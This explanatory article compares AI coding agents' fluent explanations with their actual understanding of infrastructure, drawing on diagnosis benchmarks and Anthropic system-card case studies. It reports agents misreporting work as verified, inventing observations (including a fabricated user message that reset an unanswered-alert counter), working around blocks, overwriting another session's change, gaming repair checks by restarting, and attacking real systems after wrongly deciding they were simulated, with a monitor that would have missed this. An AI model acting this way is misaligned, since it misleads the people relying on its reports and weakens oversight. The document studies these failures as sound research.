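# Fluent explanations and actual understanding in AI agents that operate software systems

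## What does it mean for an agent to understand a system, rather than explain it well?

A coding agent is a language model (a neural network that generates text) that works in a loop, reading files, running commands and using the results to choose its next step. Engineers use coding agents to write programs and, increasingly, to run and repair the systems those programs depend on. When something breaks, the agent investigates and explains what it found, usually in clear and confident prose. An agent can write such an explanation even if it understands very little of the system, so a reader who sees only the explanation may have no way to tell how well the agent understands it.

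### How a coding agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, a description of the working directory, and the user's request. The model then generates text that is either a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, or a message for the user. For a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times, and it stops when the model generates a message for the user.

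The explanation is normally in that closing message, which the model generates, like all its output, from the text in its prompt. The loop does not automatically compare the message with the system, so a check happens only if the model initiated one along the way. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long investigation the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation of another widely used coding agent, warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may get lost when this happens. Observations can presumably get lost too, so an agent writing up its findings after several hours may be working from a summary of what it saw.

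Claude Code can run any command that its user could run from a terminal. It copies each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit. Anthropic notes that no such copy exists for actions on databases, remote services or deployments (releases of software to the machines that run it). A wrong explanation may therefore result in lost data if it leads to a bad change in a live database, whereas a bad file edit takes only a few minutes to fix.

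### Why faults in infrastructure are hard to find

Infrastructure means the servers, networks, databases, configuration and deployment machinery that software runs on. Engineers often build large applications as microservices, which are small programs that call one another over a network. Many of these engineers use Kubernetes, which starts, places, connects and restarts the programs across many machines. *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026) describes how a user request often travels a long, branching path through services, the machines that host them, and database operations. A problem anywhere on the path can appear at its end.

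Engineers and agents have to work from telemetry, the records a running system produces about itself. These are logs (messages), metrics (numbers over time) and traces (the path of a request). They use these records to attempt root cause analysis, which means finding the fault that started a failure rather than the symptoms it produced. The propagation path is the chain of components through which the fault spread, from its origin to the visible symptom.

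*GALA* (2026), which proposes a diagnostic agent, gives two reasons why the task is hard. The service where people notice the problem may not be the one where it began, and different kinds of telemetry may point to different possible causes. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter in Google's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, adds that several factors may together cause a failure that none would cause alone, and that a system may fail only when it is in a particular state.

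In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) examine trajectories, which are full records of an agent's commands, what they returned, and what the agent wrote. In one trajectory, the agent queried the service where the fault began but didn't read its metrics. It then looked at the symptom again and wrongly named a service that was only affected by the fault. Someone who read only the final answer would not have seen these steps.

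Getting the system working again does not show that the agent's explanation was right, because mitigation can stop a failure without a correct diagnosis of what is wrong and why. Google tells its engineers to put mitigation first in a major outage, for instance by sending traffic elsewhere. An agent that restarts a service and sees the errors vanish has mitigated the failure but may not know what was wrong.

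### Understanding as an ability

*Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging an agent's understanding by what the agent can do. It matches each level of ability with a kind of question. "What" questions test whether the agent has the relevant facts, "why" questions test whether it can arrange them into an explanation, and "what if" questions test whether it can use the explanation to work out how things would differ under other circumstances. An agent that can answer the "what if" questions should also be able to answer the "why" questions, but an agent may explain why something happened and still be unable to say what would have happened otherwise.

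One objection is that understanding happens inside the head and a language model has nothing of the right sort inside. Barman and colleagues reply that examiners test physics students by asking questions, without inspecting their brains, and that it is unclear why a different mechanism could not produce the same ability. That seems right in practice, but *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) points out that a test which reliably indicates general ability in people may not do so in an AI system. A model that has read thousands of incident reports could answer a textbook "what if" question from memory. The questions therefore have to concern particulars of the system at hand that no textbook covers.

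Barman and colleagues focused on natural science. de Jong and De Haro (2025), in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*, extend the idea to technology, where understanding means being able to achieve an aim by using an artefact. How much understanding a person needs depends on their role. A taxi driver, for example, understands a car well enough to drive it but perhaps not well enough to repair it. On their account, an artefact is intelligible to someone who can recognise the characteristic consequences of operating it without operating it. They write about physical devices and leave software for further work, so applying the test to infrastructure goes beyond what they claim. An advantage of software is that people can often check a prediction about a program by running it.

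A working definition that combines these accounts is that an agent understands a system to the degree that it can predict how the system behaves and what effect a planned change will have, locate a fault from its symptoms, answer questions about conditions that have not occurred, and notice when an observation contradicts its own explanation.

The last of these abilities, rejecting a plausible explanation that is wrong, is easy to underrate. It requires knowing what the system would have done if the explanation were true. Google describes a case in which an application on its hosting platform became nearly ten times slower and its use of processor time almost quadrupled. Such a jump usually means more traffic or a changed configuration, and either explanation would have sounded plausible. The engineers rejected the first because traffic had spiked only briefly, while the slowness went on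 for days. They rejected the second because the slowness had begun on a Saturday, when nobody was changing the application or its environment.

Researchers often describe such abilities in terms of a system model: a representation, inside the neural network or outside it, from which one can predict how a system behaves and how it responds to a change. Research papers usually call it a "world model". Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, separate three grades of it:

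- A predictor gets the next step right. It can tell that a changed setting will make a service restart.
- A simulator chains many steps together without drifting into nonsense, gives suitably different futures for different actions, and respects the rules of the domain. It can tell that the restart will drop every open connection, that all the clients will reconnect at the same moment, and that the database may then refuse some of them.
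- An evolver revises the model itself when its predictions keep failing.

The working definition does not require an agent to have a system model of any grade, because theorists still disagree about whether an agent can operate a system competently without one.

### Two agents, one paragraph

Suppose the payment page of an online shop starts to time out. The payment service behind the page keeps a pool of 20 open database connections, because opening a new one for each payment would be slow. Each payment uses a connection and then returns it to the pool. Two coding agents, A and B, both correctly report that the service has run out of connections, so new requests wait for a free one and time out after five seconds. An engineer then asks each agent what will happen if she doubles the size of the pool.

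Agent A has read one log message, which shows that a request timed out while waiting for a connection. It answers that adding connections will stop the timeouts. The answer sounds sensible because adding connections is a common remedy for a shortage.

Agent B has also looked at how long each payment holds its connection and at what the database is doing. The arithmetic is short:

connections in use = payments per second × seconds that each payment holds a connection

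On a normal day, 200 payments arrive per second and each holds a connection for 0.05 seconds, which keeps 10 connections busy. Today each payment holds its connection for 0.15 seconds, so the service needs 30 connections. It has 20, which can handle only about 133 payments per second (20 ÷ 0.15). The queue grows by 67 payments every second, and after ten seconds a new payment has to wait five seconds for a connection.

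Agent B has also found the reason for the longer holding time. Someone started a reporting job that reads the entire payments table, and the database's disks are running at full capacity. While the job runs, the database can complete about 133 payments a second, however many connections it has. With 40 connections, each payment would take 0.3 seconds, and 40 ÷ 0.3 is again 133. So agent B answers that doubling the pool will change nothing and that stopping the report will restore the page.

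Doubling the pool from 20 connections to 40 would work if the database were nearly idle and payments held their connections for 0.15 seconds because the service waited for an outside company's slow fraud check before releasing them. Forty connections could then handle about 267 payments a second, more than the 200 that arrive. If instead a bug stopped the service from returning some of its connections, a pool of 40 would still run out, only later than a pool of 20.

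The paragraph that both agents wrote is true in all of these cases, but the right answer to the engineer's question differs between them, so the paragraph can't contain the answer. An agent that answers correctly for good reasons has to use information beyond the paragraph, and only agent B had any. Agent A would have been right by luck in the fraud-check case, which is a reason to ask more than one question.

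The example also has a propagation path, from the reporting job to the database to the payment service to the page. The reporting job and the payment service never call each other. The job slows payments only because both use the same disks. The paths that Lu and colleagues traced include links of this kind.

### True, supported, faithful

A reader can ask whether an explanation is true of the system, whether the agent's observations support it, and whether it describes how the agent actually reached its answer. An explanation that passes the last test is faithful. An explanation is plausible if a competent reader finds it convincing, but a plausible explanation may fail all three tests.

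The paragraph about the connection pool could fail any of these tests separately. An agent that opened no logs might write it because payment pages often fail this way, and the paragraph would be true but unsupported. Another agent might read a dashboard on which the pool's numbers froze during last night's outage. Its observations would support the paragraph, but the paragraph would be false. Or the engineer might mention in her request that it is "probably the pool again". If the agent takes up her suggestion, finds a log message that fits, and writes that the log message led it to the pool, its explanation is true and supported but misreports where the idea came from. Experiments on faithfulness are designed to detect this kind of mismatch.

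Scoring agents by their final answers tests only whether those answers are correct. Lu and colleagues object to this practice because a correct answer can be based on strong or weak evidence, and the engineer who must act on a diagnosis needs to know which.

An explanation can be true, supported by evidence and faithful to how the agent reached it without showing that the agent understands the system. Agent A's paragraph was true, and agent A based it on a log message that supported it, but the agent still could not say what a bigger pool would do. The three tests evaluate the explanation, so testing the agent's understanding requires asking it for something the explanation does not already contain.

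### The main positions

Some researchers hold that agents explain systems better than they understand them. *TopoEvo* (2026) describes language-model agents as good at interpreting log messages, but warns that without a structure to constrain them they may produce narratives the evidence doesn't support. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave openly available models a simplified task, with the alerts already extracted from the telemetry and tools for exploring a map of the system. They still identified 16 common kinds of reasoning failure. On this view, much of the problem would remain even with better data.

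Others think that the agents have real but partial system models. This fits the graded notion of understanding in Barman and colleagues. It also fits the grades of system model in Chu and colleagues, since an agent could predict single steps well but fail to predict a chain of ten. If this view is right, agents should do well on familiar setups of familiar software and poorly on whatever is specific to one company's system. But almost any result would fit a "partial" model unless those who hold this view say in advance which parts are missing.

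According to a third view, the shortfall lies mostly in missing evidence and skipped checks. Lu and colleagues trace wrong diagnoses to omitted evidence, misread evidence, and unsupported conclusions, and they report that an added layer of checks improved accuracy. Their list only partly supports this view, because more telemetry will not help an agent that misreads the evidence it already has. Experiments can address the disagreement. An experimenter could give agent A the database's disk readings and the list of running jobs, then ask about the pool again. If it now answers as agent B did, and also gets the fraud-check case right, its earlier failure came from missing evidence.

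## What does the gap look like in everyday engineering work?

Most mistakes that coding agents make at work stay private because the engineers' employers own the records. Anthropic has published some of its own. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which accompanied the models in June 2026, includes a study of how staff used a nearly final version before release. The two models are the same neural network with different safeguards.

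### Errors in 886 uses

Anthropic collected 886 day-to-day uses of the model and had Claude screen the transcripts. Claude used one prompt to find unambiguous problems that seemed fixable, and another to find mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make and that would surprise colleagues. Anthropic then grouped the results and reported the sizes of five groups.

| What Claude did | Uses (of 886) | Share |
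|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction, format rule or required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| Invented key details that it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

An agent that understood a system perfectly could still work around a block or ignore an instruction. The other groups, which are unsupported claims about a system or about the work, total at most 60 uses, or about 7%. The true share may be higher, because a wrong guess that nobody questioned can look just like a right one in a transcript, and in the cases Anthropic describes it was often the user who exposed the error.

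In one of the 16 cases of work wrongly reported as done or verified, an employee asked Claude to rebuild a workflow that produces a revenue report. Claude confirmed that the steps connected properly, the data types matched and a simulation of the permissions came out right. It was also supposed to run the workflow. It didn't, but told the employee that the change was "verified end-to-end". The employee ran the workflow immediately and it failed.

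### A release that looked healthy

In the longest case, an employee had just switched on a change to some classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) in Anthropic's live service and asked Claude to monitor the release. After about six minutes of data, Claude reported that everything looked healthy and that error levels had not changed at all. An hour later it still saw no reason to switch the change off, although it left that decision to the employee.

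Claude had been searching the logs for one error name. Meanwhile 77,000 errors had accumulated under other names.

Once the incident was clear, Claude estimated that it had affected 37,000 to 54,000 requests. The real number was around a million, roughly twenty times as many. Claude had relied on a log line that the service writes only when a request finishes normally. Many of the affected requests hung until the sender gave up or they reached a one-hour limit, so the count left out many of the requests that the incident had harmed most.

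Claude also listed a third type of error as part of the incident. The employee found this odd and asked whether Claude was sure. The alert for that error had fired at 21:34, about three and a half minutes before the change went live, so the change could not have caused it. Claude had taken the claim from a subagent, a separate copy of Claude it had sent to gather information. The subagent's report placed the alert four minutes before the change, and Claude repeated this timing without noticing what it implied.

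The alert contradicted an explanation, and noticing such contradictions was part of the working definition of understanding. The early health report went wrong in a related way. A count of zero for one error shows that a release is healthy only if a broken release would have raised that count. To know whether it would have, an agent has to work out in advance what failure would look like in this particular service, including whether requests could hang and leave no normal record.

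The view that agents skip checks is more charitable than the view that they lack a model of the system, and it fits this case at least as well. Once challenged, Claude correctly explained why the hung requests were missing from its table and why the timing ruled out the third error, which would have been hard to do without some understanding of how the service logs requests. The transcript can't show whether Claude had the relevant knowledge all along or put it together only after learning that its answer was wrong.

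Near the end of the session, Claude wrote that the employee had now caught a real error three times by doubting what it said, and that the mechanism had been right in the trace data throughout, but "my prose kept compressing away the load-bearing detail". This is Claude's own account, and it may be no better supported than the claims it replaced. If it is accurate, Claude's summary was worse than its investigation, and someone who read only the summary would have underestimated what Claude had found.

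### A broken cache taken for a shortage

Alex Palcuie, an engineer at Anthropic, described a similar weakness at the QCon London conference in 2026. He said that Claude mistakes correlation for causation when it helps respond to incidents. In his example, the problem was a broken cache, but Claude diagnosed a capacity shortage.

That mistake is easy to make because, on a dashboard, a broken cache can look exactly like a shortage of machines. A cache keeps copies of recent answers so that the machines behind it don't have to work them out again. When it stops working, those machines get far more requests and overload. Adding more machines might even stop the errors, which would seem to confirm the diagnosis while the cache stayed broken. Agent A made the same kind of inference about the connection pool.

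Palcuie also described the incident reports Claude writes as readable but shallow. His account is one engineer's experience and doesn't include counts, but he works for the company that makes the model and has little obvious reason to exaggerate its faults.

### A security finding from a test that never ran

Another employee was using Claude to look for bugs in a new credential vault, a feature that stores the secret tokens an agent needs to log in to other services. Claude suspected a problem if two vaults attached to the same agent each held a token under the same name, because it was unclear which token the agent would receive. Claude created a session to test this and then did nothing in it.

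The test report nevertheless described the choice of token as "indeterminate" and warned that one customer's requests could go out with another customer's credentials. Sixty turns later, the employee asked whether there was any proof. Claude checked the test session, found that it contained no events, and conceded that "indeterminate" implied an observation when the truth was "we never looked".

The claim was a reasonable hypothesis, since names can collide and a careful engineer would want to know what happens when they do. But the feature might have had a fixed rule that determined the outcome, such as giving priority to the vault attached last. General knowledge of how software tends to fail was enough to write the finding, but only the test could have shown how this vault behaved.

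Invented observations were rare in the sample, at 3 uses in 886, but Anthropic finds a much higher rate with prompts designed to elicit them. In one set of 500 prompts, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, although the model has no tool for doing so. Mythos 5 handled 87% of these honestly. In the rest, it made up the output and led the user to believe that it had used a tool. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, handled 95% honestly. Anthropic built the set from prompts on which a still older model had made things up, so it is harder than ordinary work. Anthropic attributes the lower score to Mythos 5 being more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline, which also helped it answer more factual questions correctly than Opus 4.8.

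### Typical sessions

The cases so far come from a search for failures. To show ordinary use, Anthropic had a model score a collection of internal sessions for the value of the work, then picked examples close to the median score in research, research engineering and pure engineering. It judged these sessions largely successful.

In one of them, a researcher wanted to alter a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity. Claude read the existing code, answered questions about the method, built new tools, ran the experiment and reported the results. It also found that a description in the code didn't match what the code did, and it traced a fault in the grading step to an outdated access key. Both are real diagnoses, and to catch the inaccurate description Claude had to compare an explanation with the system it described.

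In another session, an engineer asked Claude to translate a bank of test prompts into six languages. Claude found out why an access key had stopped working, walked the engineer through a fix and completed the translation. It then prepared the code change for review and described it as "verified by tonight's run", although the code had changed since that run. The engineer had to push Claude to run the final version. Claude also overwrote a change that a parallel Claude session had made to the same branch.

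A third session concerned two search tools in the kit that developers use to build their own agents on Claude Code. Claude investigated the code thoroughly, produced a workable design and wrote tests for it. But it also confidently told the engineer that the kit contained no built-in search programs because its users run it through Node, a common environment for running JavaScript. The kit does include them. Claude's inference may well hold for many packages of this kind, but it was wrong about this one, which is roughly the pattern to expect from an agent with a partial model of the system.

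Two of these ordinary, largely successful sessions contain an unsupported claim of the same type as those in the failure groups. A handful of examples can't establish a rate, but they suggest that the screening, which looked for mistakes that would embarrass a competent employee, left out less serious false statements. An engineer who worked with the model every day would probably see small errors of this kind more often than the 7% figure implies, but would also get a lot of useful work done.

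### How far to trust the sample

The data come from one company, Anthropic, reporting on its own product. Anthropic sells the model, so it has a reason to play down the model's faults. But it also has a reason to present convincing failures, because it used these examples to argue that the model can't yet replace its researchers and so stays below a risk threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic chose the published cases for severity, representativeness, breadth and how easy they are to understand, so the case with a million affected requests should not be treated as typical.

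The screening also has a weakness, because Claude did it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of an earlier Anthropic document, objects that most of the evaluators came from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. The objection applies here too, since Claude may readily accept the kinds of guesses it tends to make. There is also a little direct evidence of leniency. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more generously when told that Claude wrote them. Anthropic had not seen this in any model since Claude Opus 4.7, so it may not have affected the June sample.

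Even with these faults, transcripts are much better evidence than most public accounts of agents at work. The Financial Times linked a December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon denied that the AI was at fault. Very little is publicly known about what Kiro had read, what it expected its actions to do, or whether it had any warning that they might cause harm. An agent can cause an outage by misunderstanding the system or by doing what its permissions and instructions allow, and without a transcript nobody outside the company can tell which happened.

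### Four tests of diligence

Anthropic also ran four small tests of whether a model checks what it reports. In these tests, unlike in the sample of daily work, the experimenters know the right answer in advance.

For the test on flawed data, Anthropic gave the model a small code base and asked it to analyse a dataset. Either the data had a planted defect, such as missing values, or the code mishandled them. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 both identified the problem every time, but Mythos 5 described it more gently. In one example, 2 of 42 records had no age, and the existing script counted those people as aged zero. This lowered the average age to 35.24, compared with about 37 for the other 40 people. Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation, told the user that this went slightly beyond the request, and explained how to undo it. Mythos 5 kept the zeros and called them a "convention", but noted that they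 skewed the results.

Both models understood the effect of the zeros. But calling them a convention implies that the programmer intended them, and nothing in the example suggests that anyone meant to record people as newborns. A hurried reader could easily take "convention" as a reason to leave the script alone.

The test on honest summaries starts from a transcript of coding work with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests or missing features. The model has to summarise the work as if it had done the work itself. Some requests are neutral, and others congratulate the model first. Anthropic chose transcripts in which the original model went on to mislead the user. Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 did so far less often, though slightly more often than Opus 4.8.

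Anthropic tested for lazy investigation with questions about code that look easy but require following function calls through several files. A model that guesses what code does from its name will get them wrong. Mythos 5 missed only one, which counts against the claim that coding agents only guess from surface features.

In the overconfidence test, the model had to give the exact command for a tool it had not met in training. When it couldn't look the command up, the right response was to admit that it didn't know, and Mythos 5 did so in every case. In a second version, the user quoted a subtly wrong command from a teammate, and the model had tools to check it. Mythos 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on this version. Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation first, whereas Mythos 5 was more likely to run the command as given and correct itself afterwards, which works only if the command's effects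 can be undone.

On most of these measures, Mythos 5 looks considerably more careful than it did during the faulty release. But Anthropic calls the tests "toy" evaluations and warns that they are short, while carelessness is most likely in long sessions. The release session ran to at least 482 turns. A model may follow calls through several files when a question requires it, but still watch for only one error name when it has hours of logs to get through and no precise question to answer.

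### Newer models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a newer model released in July, reports a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 was more accurate than Opus 4.8 overall, but it also made up factual claims slightly more often instead of saying it didn't know.

The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no section on the four diligence tests, but Anthropic made related measurements. In one, a classifier flagged training episodes in which the final report contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of tasks, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Other recent models fell between 0.16% and 0.30%, so most of the improvement came before Mythos 5.1. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so these figures are minimums. They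 can't be compared with the 16 cases in 886 because the tasks and the standard of proof both differ.

Anthropic also tested the models in about 4,100 simulated sessions, in which another model played the user and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have finished a task less often than earlier models, and it was much less likely to misstate the contents of a file or a request. Mythos 5 judged the sessions, so the concern about shared assumptions applies here too.

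Anthropic's staff found the weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 more modest in daily use than those of some previous models. As with earlier models, its main weaknesses are that it often states easy-to-check guesses as facts, exaggerates how complete its work is, and fails to verify important claims. On an internal test that involved finding the causes of past problems at Anthropic, it did better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5, possibly because it tends to run shorter investigations.

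Models also still invent observations. Anthropic's monitoring found a session in which Fable 5.1 was counting consecutive alerts that no human had answered. The model claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had written "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. The counter was meant to show whether anyone was watching the alerts, and the reset falsely indicated that someone was. Anthropic puts erratic behaviour of this kind at less than 0.001% of the outputs it monitored.

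### Taking the real internet for a simulation

If an agent is wrong about whether its surroundings are real, the mistake affects all of its conclusions, whereas a mistake about a log file affects only one. In several cybersecurity exercises that came to light in 2026, Claude models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. They did have access because of a configuration mistake, and they attacked real systems. Anthropic later examined what three of the models had concluded about where they were.

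Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic showed the outputs of its commands to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the preceding history, and the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. So the model could interpret this evidence correctly, but something about being far into the task led it to a different interpretation. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence selectively to justify continuing. It isn't clear that more telemetry would have helped. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily but mostly acted as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

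An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, as a careful investigator should. Although most of the evidence indicated that it was, the model concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped its attack at once, but when Anthropic re-ran the session from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack.

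Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company. It then wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and so a permitted target, because it could reach the company's systems from the exercise network and the company shared a name with the fictional target.

Anthropic's first report, in July, stated that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic has since withdrawn that explanation, saying it should not have inferred what Claude believed solely from what Claude said it believed. Anthropic also tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

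## How often do agents find the true cause of a fault?

Records of daily work can't give a reliable rate of wrong diagnoses, because often nobody establishes the true cause. Researchers therefore cause the fault themselves. They start an application on a test cluster, send it artificial user traffic, and break something, for instance by changing the network port of the service that looks up users. The agent gets the tools an on-call engineer would have but isn't told about the change. The researchers then compare its diagnosis with the change they made.

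Early tests of diagnosis, such as OpenRCA in 2025, used recorded telemetry, so a model could examine a failure but not change the system. Several newer benchmarks use a live system, and the agent has to fix the failure as well as explain it.

### Ninety broken systems

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 such problems, which run on live Kubernetes clusters. The applications imitate real services, including a hotel booking site, a social network and a railway ticket system. The faults range from wrong settings and buggy code to failing disks. An agent can read logs, metrics and traces, and can run any command in the standard Kubernetes command-line tool. It first submits a diagnosis in plain prose, then repairs the system and reports that it has finished.

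A program checks the repair by testing whether the fault is gone and the application is healthy again. The diagnosis is prose, which is harder to grade, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares it with a description of the real fault and answers nine yes-or-no questions, three each about where the fault began, what it was, and how far its effects reached. One question is whether the diagnosis includes concrete details, such as the wrong port number. A diagnosis needs seven yeses to pass, so an agent that names the right service but gets everything about the fault itself wrong can't pass.

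Sonnet 4.6 also ran inside two of the four agents tested, which raises the earlier worry about a model grading its own family. A human expert independently judged 100 of the diagnoses and agreed with Sonnet on 95, which offers some reassurance.

Clark and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex and Stratus, an agent built to repair cloud systems. They ran Stratus with two models, Sonnet 4.6 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Each agent attempted every problem three times in a quiet system and three times with unrelated disturbances. In the table, the first figure is for the quiet system and the second is for the disturbed one.

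| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 75.6% → 76.3% | 60.7% → 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 63.7% → 61.9% | 53.3% → 45.9% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 78.5% → 61.1% | 54.8% → 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% → 38.1% | 40.4% → 41.9% | 27.4% → 26.7% |

The best agent found the cause in almost three quarters of the quiet runs. This suggests that agents do more than tell plausible stories, since an agent couldn't identify, for example, a recently changed port number just from general knowledge of how software fails. But the largest test system has only 40 microservices, while big companies run thousands, so an agent at work has many more places to look.

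### Evidence found and set aside

The disturbances are events that happen in any busy system, such as a program that crashes and restarts by itself or a network link that briefly drops data. Every five minutes, the benchmark software started two of them at random and let them run for two minutes. Diagnosis got worse for every agent, by about ten points in three cases. Repair hardly changed, except for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, which often ran out of time.

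Clark and colleagues read the trajectories and found that all the agents tended to treat the first plausible oddity as the failure. The oddity could be a disturbance or a normal feature of the application. In one problem, the front end of an online shop lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. Stratus settled on a different program with a low memory limit, and Claude Code settled on the software that collects traces.

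In several runs, agents came across evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the disturbance they were investigating.

Something similar happened when Clark and colleagues set an invalid password on a database, and the service that used it crashed because it could no longer log in. Agents often blamed a shortage of memory, because the containers (the packages in which the programs ran) had low memory limits. Yet they had seen that a basic network connection to the database succeeded while the application's connection failed. A wrong password would produce that pattern, but a memory shortage would not be expected to. In one run, the agent mentioned the password-setting command several times as a possible cause but still submitted the memory explanation.

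By the working definition of understanding, this agent fell short because it did not notice that an observation contradicted its explanation. It had the evidence and had thought of the right hypothesis, which it could have confirmed by trying the password, so extra telemetry would probably have made little difference.

### Faults below and between programs

The overall figures average over a large difference between kinds of problem. Clark and colleagues took 34 of the 90 problems from older benchmarks and modelled another 43 on similar failures. Claude Code diagnosed 74.5% of the first group and 81.4% of the second in a quiet system. The other 13 problems involve failures that the older benchmarks lacked, such as hardware faults and combinations of causes, and Claude Code diagnosed 38.5% of them. Codex's rate fell to 25.6%. These percentages are rough, because 13 problems is a small sample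 and Claude Code oddly did better on them with disturbances than without, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

In one of the 13 problems, a disk intermittently returned errors when databases tried to read their files, and the databases crashed with an input/output error. Across nine quiet runs by three agents, no diagnosis earned more than two of the nine points, and none identified the kind of fault. The agents blamed dropped connections, too many user requests, or the application's failure to handle the error gracefully, and none proposed checking the disk.

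Other problems concern metastable failures, in which a brief overload pushes a system into a bad state that sustains itself. Suppose a hotel booking site gives up on any internal request after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. If its processors slow down for a moment, requests time out and the retries multiply the traffic, which keeps requests timing out long after the processors have recovered. Clark and colleagues paired a bad application setting with a limit on computing resources. Agents usually found the setting, which shows up in traces, but almost never found the limit, which causes no error message. No agent explained how the two interacted.

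One wrong answer from this group is a good example of a fluent explanation. A bad setting was making the programs stop constantly to clear out unused memory. The agent saw a gap of about 300 milliseconds between two services, although the second finished its own work in microseconds. It concluded that a network rule was adding about 150 milliseconds in each direction on the second service's connection. The system had no such rule, though the arithmetic was right and engineers do use such rules to imitate slow networks. The agent went on to propose fixes for the rule and never inspected the memory setting.

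### Repairs without a diagnosis

An agent can restart a program or roll back the last change to it without knowing what was wrong. Clark and colleagues report that in ITBench, an earlier benchmark from IBM, a loop that only restarts programs can pass 8 of the 18 repair problems, because restarting clears the alert even though the defect remains. Their own checks examine the live system instead of the alert, which makes it harder for an agent to get credit for a repair that doesn't fix the defect.

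Even with the stricter checks, agents repaired the system in 22% to 62% of the runs in which they had submitted a wrong diagnosis, compared with 68% to 89% of those with a correct one. Clark and colleagues take the difference as a sign that a correct diagnosis guides the repair. It probably does, but part of the difference may arise because some problems are easy both to diagnose and to fix.

An engineer usually faces the reverse question. She has watched the agent's repair work and wants to know whether to believe its explanation. For Claude Code in the quiet system, 1,000 runs would give about 756 successful repairs, of which 607 came with a correct diagnosis:

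607 ÷ 756 ≈ 80%

Before the outcome of the repair is known, the chance that the diagnosis is correct is about 73%. A successful repair raises this by only seven or eight points. A failed repair changes the estimate more, because only 119 of the 244 runs without a successful repair (49%) had a correct diagnosis. For Stratus with Kimi K2.5, a successful repair is stronger evidence and raises the chance from 40% to 68%, but about a third of its successful repairs still followed a wrong diagnosis. Across all agents and conditions, between 16% and 36% of successful repairs did.

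These figures somewhat overstate how often agents repair what they don't understand, because the agent makes its diagnosis before the repair and may learn something in between. In the quiet system, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Clark and colleagues saw agents form new hypotheses when a failure persisted. They also saw agents match a familiar symptom to a standard remedy that happened to work. In both cases the first explanation was wrong, and an engineer may already have copied it into the incident report.

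### Diagnosis from a frozen record

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), which draws on the older IBM problems, excludes lucky repairs by not letting the agent repair anything. The agent receives files recorded during each of 59 incidents and must list the Kubernetes objects responsible. In one incident, the cause was a network policy that blocked all the ports of a shop's front end.

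An agent that misses any true cause scores zero for that attempt. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its list that is correct, so listing one true cause and one wrong object gives 50%. When the benchmark appeared in May, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score at 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46% and Qwen3.7 Max with 42%. Opus 4.7 must have found all the true causes in at least 47% of its attempts, and perhaps in noticeably more, because wrong extras lower the score. The problems and grading differ from SREGym's, so the lower figure doesn't mean that Opus 4.7 is worse at diagnosis than Sonnet 4.6.

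Longer investigations did not produce better answers. GPT-5.5 took an average of 31 turns per incident, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 and scored 30%. According to Artificial Analysis and IBM, models that investigated longer tended to add symptoms, or the tool that had injected the fault, to their list of causes. The deduction for naming that tool is debatable, because the tool did cause the failure and an agent in real use would never encounter one.

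Clark and colleagues argue against frozen records because an agent working from one can't try something and see how the system responds, which is a large part of troubleshooting. The advantage of a frozen record is that every model sees the same evidence.

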